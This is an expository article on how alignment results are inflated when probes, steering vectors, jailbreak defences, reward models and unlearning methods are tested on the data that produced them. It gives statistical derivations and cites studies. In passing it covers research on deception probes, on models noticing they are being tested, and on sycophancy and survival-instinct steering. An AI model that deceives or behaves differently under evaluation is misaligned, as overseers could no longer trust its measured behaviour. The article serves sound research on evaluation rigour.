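# Alignment results tested on the data that produced them

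## What it means to test a result on its own data

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. In many of their experiments, they collect examples such as statements, conversations or harmful requests, use them to build something like a detector or a filter, and report how well it works. If they test it on the same examples they used to build it, or on closely related ones, the score tends to be too high.

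Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model internally distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The researcher collects 200 short statements, labels each one true or false, and runs them through the model. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each statement. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, which alignment researchers call a linear probe, to the activations from one layer. The probe assigns a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. It correctly classifies 198 of the same 200 statements used to fit it.

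A probe's 99% score on the same 200 statements it was trained on is weak evidence that it has found anything about truth. With thousands of weights and only 200 statements, a linear classifier can usually separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. We would therefore expect a score of about 99% whether the probe found a real difference between true and false statements or only fitted chance features of these 200.

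### Deriving, choosing, scoring

To produce such a number, the researcher derives something from examples (the derivation data), chooses its settings, and scores it. For the probe, deriving means fitting the weights. Choosing settings means deciding which layer to use, how to combine the activations of the separate words, and where to put the threshold between "true" and "false". The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied only one model and three behaviours, but still had two ways of computing a direction, three ways of pooling words and many layers to choose from.

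Data can pass between these steps even when the researcher is careful. For example, a researcher might set aside 100 fresh statements, try the probe at all 32 layers, and report the layer that does best on them. The researcher didn't fit the probe on those statements, but did use them to choose the layer. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) treats validation data as unsuitable for an independent evaluation because they are used to make decisions during development. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, likewise count any subset used to help decide when to stop training as development data, whatever its label.

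Test scores also influence the next version of a system. Drawing on a project on recognising songs in concert recordings, Meiklejohn (2026) writes in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* that "the researcher is part of the information path." A developer sees which songs the system confuses, adds a feature, moves a threshold and runs the test again. The test labels have then changed the system, even though the fitting procedure never used them.

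Neuroscientists commonly use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting and testing on the same data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this among the errors that reviewers should catch. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the blanket claim that using data twice invalidates an inference, and cites a narrower version in which the harm arises when the test statistic is not independent of the selection rule. By that standard, it is harmless to drop statements because a file was corrupt, but not because the probe got them wrong.

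### Three tests for one probe

The 198 out of 200 comes from a same-data test, meaning a test on the data used to derive the result or to choose settings. It supports the claim that some weighted sum at this layer of that model separates those 200 statements.

In a same-source test, the researcher scores the finished probe on unused statements from the same dataset or the same generating program. A good result rules out chance as the explanation and supports a claim about further statements of the same kind, but that kind can be very narrow. One well-known truth probe was fitted on two datasets of simple sentences, one about cities and one about Spanish-to-English translations. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the original version, fitted on bare sentences, can struggle when the statements appear in a chat. Testing it on more held-out sentences about cities would not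 have revealed this problem.

A new-source test uses items from a different dataset, generator, format or type of attack. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception probes from 306 true facts, each placed after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to deceive. They held back a fifth of the facts for a same-source test. They based their conclusions on the probes' scores on 742 role-play examples, in which a character has an incentive to lie, and 54 examples from another collection, because a same-source score cannot show whether a probe has learned deception or something that merely accompanies it in the training set.

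Medical statistics has close counterparts to all three. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call them apparent performance, internal validation and external validation. They also complain that authors often call the two halves of a randomly split dataset "independent", even though both come from the same place.

Using data from a new source doesn't guarantee a sound test either. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) warn against external tests on whatever dataset is convenient, because a population unlike the intended one can make a result look better or worse than it should. A single new dataset is also a sample of one. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes a similar point about brain imaging, where many researchers compare small, highly variable sets of pictures or words, though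 few would compare five highly variable people with five others.

Shrinkage is the fall in a score when a more independent test replaces a less independent one. (Statisticians also use the word for deliberately pulling a model's estimates towards zero.) Sperrin and colleagues give a modest example from a model of muscle injury in elite footballers. The model's score for telling injured players from uninjured ones fell from 0.64 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, after a correction for testing the model on the same players it was fitted to. A score can shrink when the test uses fresh items instead of reused ones, settings fixed in advance instead of the best of many, or data from a new source. A small drop from one of these changes is only weak evidence that the others would also cause small drops.

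### Four routes of overlap

Researchers often overestimate how independent their tests are. The data used to derive a result can overlap with the data used to score it in four ways: both contain the same items, both contain near-copies or items built from shared templates, researchers chose settings using the test items, or both come from the same dataset or generator.

Identical items mostly end up in both the training and test sets by accident. *PRISM* (2026) rebuilt the data split of a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. The released code added some examples twice, so 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training set. It also split the real and hypothetical versions of each prompt independently, which left 676 of 1,370 test examples with a near-copy in the training set. A plain word-counting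 classifier scored 96.5% on this split and 96.0% on a cleaned one, so the overlap does not explain that classifier's success. *PRISM* predicts that the overlap would inflate a probe's score, which is plausible but has not been measured.

Near-copies of training examples can also lower a test score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used question-answering examples stored in pairs with opposite labels. A random split often put one example of a pair in training and the other in the test, and the probe gave the test example the label it had learned for the training example. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when the split kept each pair together.

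Overlap between the data that produced a result and the data used to test it is harder to spot when items are generated from templates, because no two items look alike. The templates for GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems, all derive from 100 original questions, at up to three levels of difficulty. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) first divided the templates within each level into a pilot set and a held-out set, with no template in both. Across 20 such splits, the pilot set held about 35 original questions, and 28 to 37 of them also appeared in the held-out set at another level. The remedy is to split by original question, or more generally by whatever will be new when someone relies on the result.

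Choosing settings by their scores on the test items can inflate the reported result even if none of those items were used in training. This is a selection effect, because when a researcher tries enough layers, thresholds or prompts, the best score is partly luck. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a study of 2,047 tabular datasets, Roth (2026) treats this selection as a separate mechanism from memorising duplicates because the two respond differently to dataset size and model flexibility.

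A shared dataset or generator is the hardest of these to notice, because the split between training and test data can be flawless. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. The test prompts were in a benchmark format, with features such as multiple-choice options. When the experimenters rewrote ordinary prompts in that format, the standard probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on data in which format and context varied separately had an error of 7.2%. On held-out prompts with the original mix of formats, a probe that detected only format would have scored as well as one that detected whether a prompt came from a test.

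### Five kinds of result

A steering vector, which is closely related to a probe, is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Researchers usually compute it from pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour and one not, by subtracting the average activation of the second group from that of the first. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its pairs from templates (a professional email about the quarter's results and a text to a friend about the same quarter) and tests on 50 separate prompts, some with a new topic or genre.

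Linear probes classify without changing the model. Their usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth probes scored above 0.95 on their own domains, but one scored about 0.28 on other datasets, meaning it usually ranked the negative example higher.

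A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak defence is anything that blocks such prompts, such as extra training, a filter or a standing instruction. Defences are scored by attack success rate, and a lower rate is better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. A same-data test scores a defence on the same attacks the developer used to build it.

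A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. It learns from pairs in which a person or an AI system preferred one answer, the "chosen", over the other, the "rejected". An audit looks for systematic flaws in the scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, checks for sycophancy by adding the user's guess to a question and seeing whether the reward model then favours answers that agree with it. The derivation data are the examples on which the auditor found the flaw. Reward models' training data can also overlap with their ordinary benchmarks. About 5,000 of the training prompts for *Skywork-Reward* (2024) may have overlapped with RewardBench, a leading benchmark, though the models improved once the developers removed the contamination. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen human prompts to avoid this kind of overlap.

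Unlearning methods try to remove specific information or abilities from a trained model. They use a forget set, which contains examples of what to remove, and often a retain set, which contains examples of what to keep. For forgetting, *LACUNA* (2026) requires the model's output to change both on the forget set and on prompts with a similar meaning that were not used in the unlearning.

### Claims about items and claims about behaviour

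Some claims are about the derivation data itself, and it is right to test them on that data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, count dependence between training and test samples as an error unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. In their example, a study of tissue images had the same patients in its training and test sets, which was an error because the study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. Sperrin and colleagues go further, arguing that when a hospital builds a model on its own patients and only for its own use, other hospitals' data would add little, and the development data can be enough if the analysts correct for optimism by repeating every modelling step.

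If a developer says that 50 published jailbreak prompts no longer succeed against a model, running those prompts settles whether the claim is true, at least for that version of the model and its settings. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive statement. "The model now resists jailbreaks" is an inference about a population of attacks. The 50 prompts are a sample of that population, and a bad one if the developer trained the model on them.

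Unlearning has the clearest cases on each side. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates data-level unlearning, where the model should end up as if it had never trained on certain exact texts, from knowledge-level unlearning, where it should also lose everything that follows from those texts. If a person asks a company to remove one named document, the test has to use that document. Even then the tester has to choose prompts, and a model that no longer recites the document after its first line may still do so after another cue. A model that never recites the document may also still be influenced by it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns against treating the suppression of information in a model's outputs as interchangeable with eliminating the influence of training data on its parameters.

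When a method is meant to remove knowledge from a model, the test has to include questions the model was not trained on. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. A method might train a model not to answer how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A tester can then ask which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, or how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. A model that fails only on the first wording has not forgotten the fact. Jia and colleagues point out that unlearning lacks the natural validation set of ordinary machine learning, because the forget set is the material to remove and nobody has defined what counts as close to it. Anyone who claims that the knowledge is gone therefore has to build a validation set.

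## How fitting, selection and shared sources raise scores

Testing on reused data overstates a result by an amount that depends on what the researcher used the data for. A direction fitted to 200 examples of pure noise can score almost perfectly on those examples. Choosing the best of 100 settings on 100 prompts can add about 12 points to the score. If development and testing share a grader or a dataset, collecting more data does not remove their shared error from the score.

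### Fitting noise

Suppose a researcher fits a direction to data whose labels mean nothing. Each of the n examples is a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from isotropic noise, which varies equally in every direction. The researcher randomly assigns half of the examples to a "positive" group and half to a "negative" group, then subtracts the average of the negatives from the average of the positives to get the direction. Steering vectors and the simplest linear probes come from the same difference of means.

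To classify an example, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. A total above zero counts as positive. Each example helped to form the direction, so its total includes its product with itself, a sum of d squares that comes to about d. This always pushes the example towards its own group. The total also includes the example's products with the n − 1 others, which have random signs and a combined standard deviation of about √(nd). The example therefore lands about d/√(nd) = √(d/n) standard deviations on the correct side of zero.

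With d = 4,096, a common width for the activations of a medium-sized language model, and n = 200, the self-product is about 4,096 and the standard deviation of the rest of the total is about 900. The self-product is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations, and a normally distributed quantity falls that far below its mean only a few times in a million. The direction therefore classifies practically all of its own 200 examples correctly. A fresh example has no self-product in its total, so accuracy on fresh data is 50%. More data narrows this gap slowly. With 20,000 noise examples, the same-data accuracy would still be about 67%.

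Real activations behave as if d were smaller, because their numbers are correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance. The formula still holds if we replace d with an effective dimension, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the uncorrelated directions. When all directions vary equally, the effective dimension equals d. If one direction had half of the variance and the other 4,095 shared the rest evenly, the effective dimension would be only about 4. With an effective dimension of 50, 200 noise examples would land on average half a standard deviation on the correct side, for a same-data accuracy of about 69%.

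This benefit applies to differences of means. Logistic regression, another common way to fit a probe, can put large weights on directions that hardly vary, so it can usually still fit coin-toss labels perfectly, as with the 200 statements, unless the researcher penalises large weights.

Labels can also leak in through a preparatory step such as feature selection. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 60 random labels and 10,000 noise features. In the flawed version, the researcher ranks the features by how well each one predicts all 60 labels, keeps the best, and only then runs ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats this for every tenth. This gets 56 of the 60 labels correct, or 93.3%. Ranking the features again within each training portion gets 31 correct, or 51.7%. Baygin and colleagues chose these counts as a teaching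 example, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it. Picking the neurons that best separate all the examples and then cross-validating a probe on those neurons is the same mistake.

Roth found that, in real tables of data, choosing features before splitting the data raised the AUROC by only 0.001 on average across 72 datasets with fewer features than examples. The average increase was 0.018 across 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten examples, and the increase reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as examples. The probe described above has 20 features (activation dimensions) for every example (statement).

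### Choosing the best of many settings

Suppose the researcher uses the test prompts only to choose between k settings, such as combinations of layer and strength for a steering vector, and that every setting would succeed on the same proportion p of all prompts of this kind. On a sample of N prompts, each setting's measured success rate varies by chance around p, with standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)/N). If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest-scoring setting scores on average about σ·m_k above p, where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m_k is 0.56 for two settings, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

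With 100 prompts and p = 50%, σ is 0.05. The best of 100 settings then scores about 12.5 points too high (0.05 × 2.51 ≈ 0.125), so the researcher reports 62.5% for a setting whose true rate is 50%. Trying ten times as many settings would raise the inflation only to about 16 points. The number of prompts matters more, since using 400 would halve the inflation. Getting it below one point with 100 settings would still take about 16,000 prompts.

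Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, derive the same formula for recursive self-improvement, where an AI system proposes changes to itself and keeps those that raise its score. In their "null loop", no proposal is any better than the initial system. After 99 proposals the loop has still accepted about four on average, and the reported gain is 2.51σ. In an audit on tasks that played no part in the choice, the average gain is zero. A researcher who keeps adjusting a jailbreak defence and rerunning the same prompts is in much the same position, and can expect about four of 99 useless adjustments to set a new record.

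In practice the inflation is usually smaller than the formula gives, because the errors of different settings are correlated. If a steering vector fails on a prompt at layer 15, it will often fail at layer 16 too. Shared errors move every score up or down together, so they can't make one setting stand out. If every pair of settings has errors with correlation ρ, the expected inflation is σ·m_k·√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the 12.5 points become about 4. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call their result a reference point rather than a bound, and note that with perfectly correlated errors the loop would accept nothing. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) centers on the same idea. Real differences between settings also reduce the inflation, because the winner is then more likely to be a good setting and not only a lucky one.

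Many small choices can add up, though. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded about 0.01, which happens easily by chance. The analyst then built a classifier from a majority vote of the 500 variables with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check variables one at a time, but each check favored variables that happened to match the held-out labels slightly, and combining 500 of them raised the score by about 13 points.

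### What selection costs in controlled experiments

Roth made the broadest measurements of these effects, using 2,047 datasets. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification problem, and the median one has about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. For each kind of leak, Roth ran a correct workflow and one with a single deliberate error on the same splits of the data, and compared their AUROC. Preprocessing the whole dataset before splitting it, for example by rescaling the columns, raised the AUROC by at most 0.005, although textbooks warn about this error at length. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores ("peeking") raised it by about 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by about 0.045.

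I would not read the two larger figures as exact costs.

Roth compared peeking with picking a configuration at random, so part of the 0.040 is the real benefit of picking a better configuration. With only one configuration to choose from, the difference should have been zero, but it was −0.021, which suggests that the two workflows were not perfectly matched. The gain from picking the best seed also varies between experiments. In another of Roth's tests, the best of ten seeds gained 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result whatever the seed.

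The dependence on sample size is clearer. Roth drew subsamples of different sizes and measured the AUROC inflation in each:

| Examples | Peeking | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

The last two rows come from a different, smaller group of datasets, which may partly explain the sharp fall in the seed column. The gain from choosing a lucky seed almost disappears in large samples, as expected if it is only noise. The gain from peeking levels off at nearly 0.04, which Roth attributes to real differences between the algorithms. Both effects were largest in samples of between 50 and a few hundred items, the size of many alignment test sets. But nobody has tested whether these figures hold for language models, since Roth studied only tabular data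 and leaves text and images as an open question.

The nearest evidence on language models comes from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). The researchers trained 36,000 models, including small pretrained language models fine-tuned on three tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of learning rate and other settings, then chose one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy raised the reported accuracy by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks and by only about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images.

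When Fregonara and colleagues treated every model the same way, the rankings hardly changed. When they tuned one model on the test data but not its rivals, 18 of 40 models moved up in the ranking. Alignment papers often make this second kind of comparison when they use the best of many settings for their own method and default settings for the baselines. The experiment differs from most alignment work because Fregonara and colleagues trained whole classifiers rather than fitting probes or steering vectors.

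### Shared graders and shared sources

Fresh prompts don't help much if the grader has the same biases as the one used in development. Chen and colleagues describe the development judge's score as the true quality of a system plus a systematic bias plus noise. Selection favours changes that the judge scores highly, so the bias tends to grow along with the quality. A second grader, scoring fresh tasks, shares a proportion λ of that bias. If the rest of its error averages zero, the gain it measures overstates the true gain by λ times the growth in the bias.

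For example, suppose a judge model scores long answers too highly, and a developer tunes a steering vector until its score rises by 10 points, 6 from better answers and 4 from longer ones. If the developer uses the same judge in the same way on fresh prompts (λ = 1), the measured gain is still 10 points. It would be 8 points with a judge that had half the length bias, and 6 with a judge that had none. The proposition is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that a test needs both fresh tasks and a grader with different errors.

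Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee that λ is small. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Zhou in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, although the accuracy of those answers against a hidden answer key stayed the same. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers it had accepted. To estimate λ, a researcher needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the answer, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled examples. Open-ended qualities such as helpfulness often have no such reference.

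A shared dataset can raise scores in a similar way, as with the probe that mistook ordinary prompts in a benchmark format for tests. Testing that probe on ten times as many held-out prompts with the original mix of formats would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. A larger sample reduces the inflation from fitting and selection, but not the inflation from a shared dataset.

Roth measured one version of this problem by comparing random splits with splits that train on earlier rows and test on later ones. Across 14 datasets with real timestamps, the random splits scored 0.023 higher on average, after a correction for the amount of training data. Across 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no effect, the difference was −0.006. Only 8 of the 14 datasets showed a positive effect, so a few, such as one on credit card fraud, account for much of the average.

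### Evidence that reused tests do little harm

The worst cases above are rare in the best-studied part of machine learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been comparing models on the old test sets for almost a decade, often tuning them on the test images. On the new images, the accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

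Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided having to collect new data by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. Some competitions received more than 30,000 submissions, yet accuracy on the two parts usually differed by less than one point, even among the top entries.

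The exceptions mostly had test sets that were small or whose parts were not comparable. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

Later work broadly agrees. Tuning can settle on a configuration that does better on validation data than one it tried earlier, but worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that this did not happen in about 60% of runs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that heavy reuse had apparently not been a problem.

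Researchers still disagree about why ImageNet scores fell. Roth cites the drop as evidence that years of test reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For the original ImageNet, paid workers picked the photographs that showed a given object, and a photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The main new test set matched the selection frequencies of the old one, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower. When Recht and colleagues used only the photographs that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Changing how the photographs were filtered therefore shifted accuracy by 13.9 points, more than the whole drop. Recht and colleagues concede that test reuse could still have lowered every model's accuracy on new data by about the same amount, which their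 comparison between models would not detect.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a selection effect in the matching. With about ten workers per photograph, the measured frequencies were noisy. The new candidates came directly from Flickr and were on average less clear than ImageNet's photographs, which had already passed a filter. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to owe it to luck than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which are still fair even though their record matches a rigged coin's.

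When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per photograph, the old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although Recht and colleagues had found the new ones slightly higher. After correcting for this, only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Test reuse may explain some of that remainder, but so may other differences between the two sets. The evidence favours a changed distribution as the main cause.

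This is only partly reassuring for alignment research. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, while a steering vector may be tested on 100 prompts. Stable rankings also support claims that one model is better than another, but alignment papers often claim a specific level of performance, such as a defence that blocks 95% of attacks. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than ten points even though the rankings held.

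### Nested cross-validation and the reusable holdout

Nested cross-validation separates choosing a setting from scoring it when there is too little data for a large test set. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts and puts one aside. The researcher then compares the settings using an inner round of cross-validation on the other nine parts, refits the best one on all nine, and scores it once on the part put aside. The researcher repeats this for each of the ten parts. Every step that depends on the data, including any ranking of features, has to take place inside the loop. In the example with 100 equally good settings, the average score would be about 50% rather than 62.5%.

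The score describes the whole procedure rather than one particular probe, because different rounds may choose different layers. With ten outer parts, five inner parts and 20 candidate settings, the procedure takes 1,010 fits, and with 1,024 settings it takes 51,210. Running that many fits is practical for a linear probe on stored activations, but much less so for a steering vector, where each new setting means generating and grading more text. Baygin and colleagues recommend nesting when the search is extensive or the dataset is small, and see little benefit when the researcher has fixed every setting in advance and has a large untouched test set.

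Cross-validation also gives misleading error bars, because its training sets overlap. Roth found that 95% confidence intervals computed in the usual way contained the score on a large held-out sample only about 55% of the time. If all ten parts come from one dataset, nested cross-validation is still a same-source test. To test on a new source, the researcher has to hold out whole datasets, for example by training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out (a leave-one-dataset-out test).

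Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which lets a researcher consult the same held-out data many times by limiting what each answer reveals about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the researcher learns only that the result held up. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The method's guarantee against overfitting to the held-out data comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how to publish results that barely depend on any single record.

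In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and in a second simulation it still let the analyst find 20 variables that carried a signal. Those runs used looser settings than the proof requires. The method also needs a lot of data, because its guaranteed margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of held-out examples. With 100 prompts, that margin would be wider than the 12.5 points of inflation the method was supposed to prevent.

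The null control recommended by Chen and colleagues is a simpler check that works at any size. It repeats the entire search with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help. For a probe, the researcher can shuffle the labels, refit the probe at every layer and record the best score. If the best layer reaches 60% on shuffled labels, then 62% on the real labels is no evidence that the probe has found anything.

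## Steering vectors

Researchers compute a steering vector by subtracting averages, as with the direction fitted to noise in the last section, but they score it by how much it changes the model's behaviour. Chance features of the examples used to build the vector should do little to raise this score, since they rarely push a model towards a particular answer. Reported results are more likely to be inflated by the choice of layer and strength, and by test questions that resemble the ones used to build the vector.

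### From contrast pairs to a score

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method that many later studies follow. The method starts with multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. In one question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the model reads that people would like it to use more slang and chooses whether to consent.

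The researcher makes two copies of each question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The copies are otherwise identical, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the topic and wording. Averaging over n pairs at layer L gives the steering vector:

v = (1/n) · Σᵢ [a_L(qᵢ, positive answer) − a_L(qᵢ, negative answer)]

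Here a_L(q, answer) is the list of activations at layer L when the model reads the answer letter after question q. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model produces its reply:

h′ = h + αv

A positive strength α should make the behaviour more common, and a negative one rarer. In a multiple-choice test, the score is usually the model's probability for the letter matching the behaviour. In free writing, another model rates how strongly the reply shows the behaviour.

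Researchers have to choose the layer and strength of steering by trial and error. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that steering Llama 3 8B worked better as the strength increased to about 2, then worse beyond that because the model began to write gibberish. The 70B version tolerated strengths up to about 6.

The data used to derive a steering vector can affect its test score in the ways described earlier. For example, the researcher may try the vector at every layer on the test questions, or give those questions the same lettered options as the ones used to derive it. When the model writes free-form replies, the judge that scores them may also have selected the examples used to derive the vector.

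### Protocols of the best-known studies

Panickssery and colleagues derived vectors for seven behaviours and tested each one on 50 held-out questions in the same format. They also used those 50 questions to choose the best layer, trying every layer at strengths of 1 and −1. Choosing the layer on the test questions makes this a same-data test, even though the vectors came from other questions.

This reuse probably did little harm. The effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours, so the choice of layer did not depend on luck with one set of 50 questions. For the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, the best layer was 13. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) later found the same best layer using separate validation questions. Most of the effects were also large. In the 13B model, adding the vectors at a strength of 1 raised the average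 probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and that of answers showing a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63. The exception was sycophancy, where the probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used separate instructions to build, select and test their steering vector. They subtracted a model's average activations on 128 harmless instructions from those on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several positions after the instruction, which gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. They chose among the candidates using 32 further instructions of each kind, based on how well each vector could switch refusal on and off without changing much else. They tested the chosen vector on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench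 and 159 from HarmBench, and removed any instruction that appeared in more than one set.

JailbreakBench was used only for testing, but HarmBench also supplied the harmful instructions for choosing the vector. The harmless instructions for both choosing and testing the vector came from Alpaca, so the evidence that it makes models refuse harmless requests does not come from a new source.

Even a careful split covers only the kinds of example the researchers thought to include. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The vectors pointed in distinct directions, but adding any one of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The single direction therefore described the effect of steering better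 than it described how the model represents refusal.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues extended the method to character traits such as sycophancy. A language model writes a set of questions, along with instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The model being studied answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge discards answers that don't show or avoid the trait as instructed. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups of answers. Chen's team split the questions for each trait between extraction and evaluation, so the evaluation is a same-source test.

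*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models with persona vectors, measures how far the strongest steering raises a trait on a scale from 0 to 100. It averages this rise over all the candidate layers, so a layer that does well by chance affects the result less than it would if only the best layer were reported. To count as steerable, a trait must start below 70 and rise by at least 10 points. The audit also reports failures, in a category for "intractable" traits.

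Two benchmarks from 2025 try to make tests of steering methods comparable. AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, uses half of the test instructions to choose each method's steering strength for a concept, then scores the method on the other half. Simple prompting beat the steering methods in that test. SteeringControl combines 17 evaluation datasets. It argues that existing results are hard to compare because even studies of the same behaviour, such as refusal, derive their vectors from different distributions, formats and criteria. Two refusal vectors may therefore score differently because of the examples used to derive them, not the method.

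### Questions that move the wrong way

An average over 50 questions doesn't show how the vector affects each one. Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions in 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of model-written questions about opinions, personality and AI risk. They derived each vector from 40% of a dataset, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half, usually about 500 questions. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

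For each test question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the intended answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. Because the line uses all seven strengths, they never had to pick the best one.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. Many questions had a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half the questions did. The average can still be positive. If 55% of the questions gain two units and 45% lose one, the average gain is 0.65 units.

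The test questions came from the same dataset as the derivation data but were not used to derive the vector or choose the layer, so these failures are not shrinkage. If a researcher applied one of these vectors to new prompts and it had the opposite of the intended effect on half of them, it would be a mistake to blame the new prompts, because the same thing had happened on about half of the original ones.

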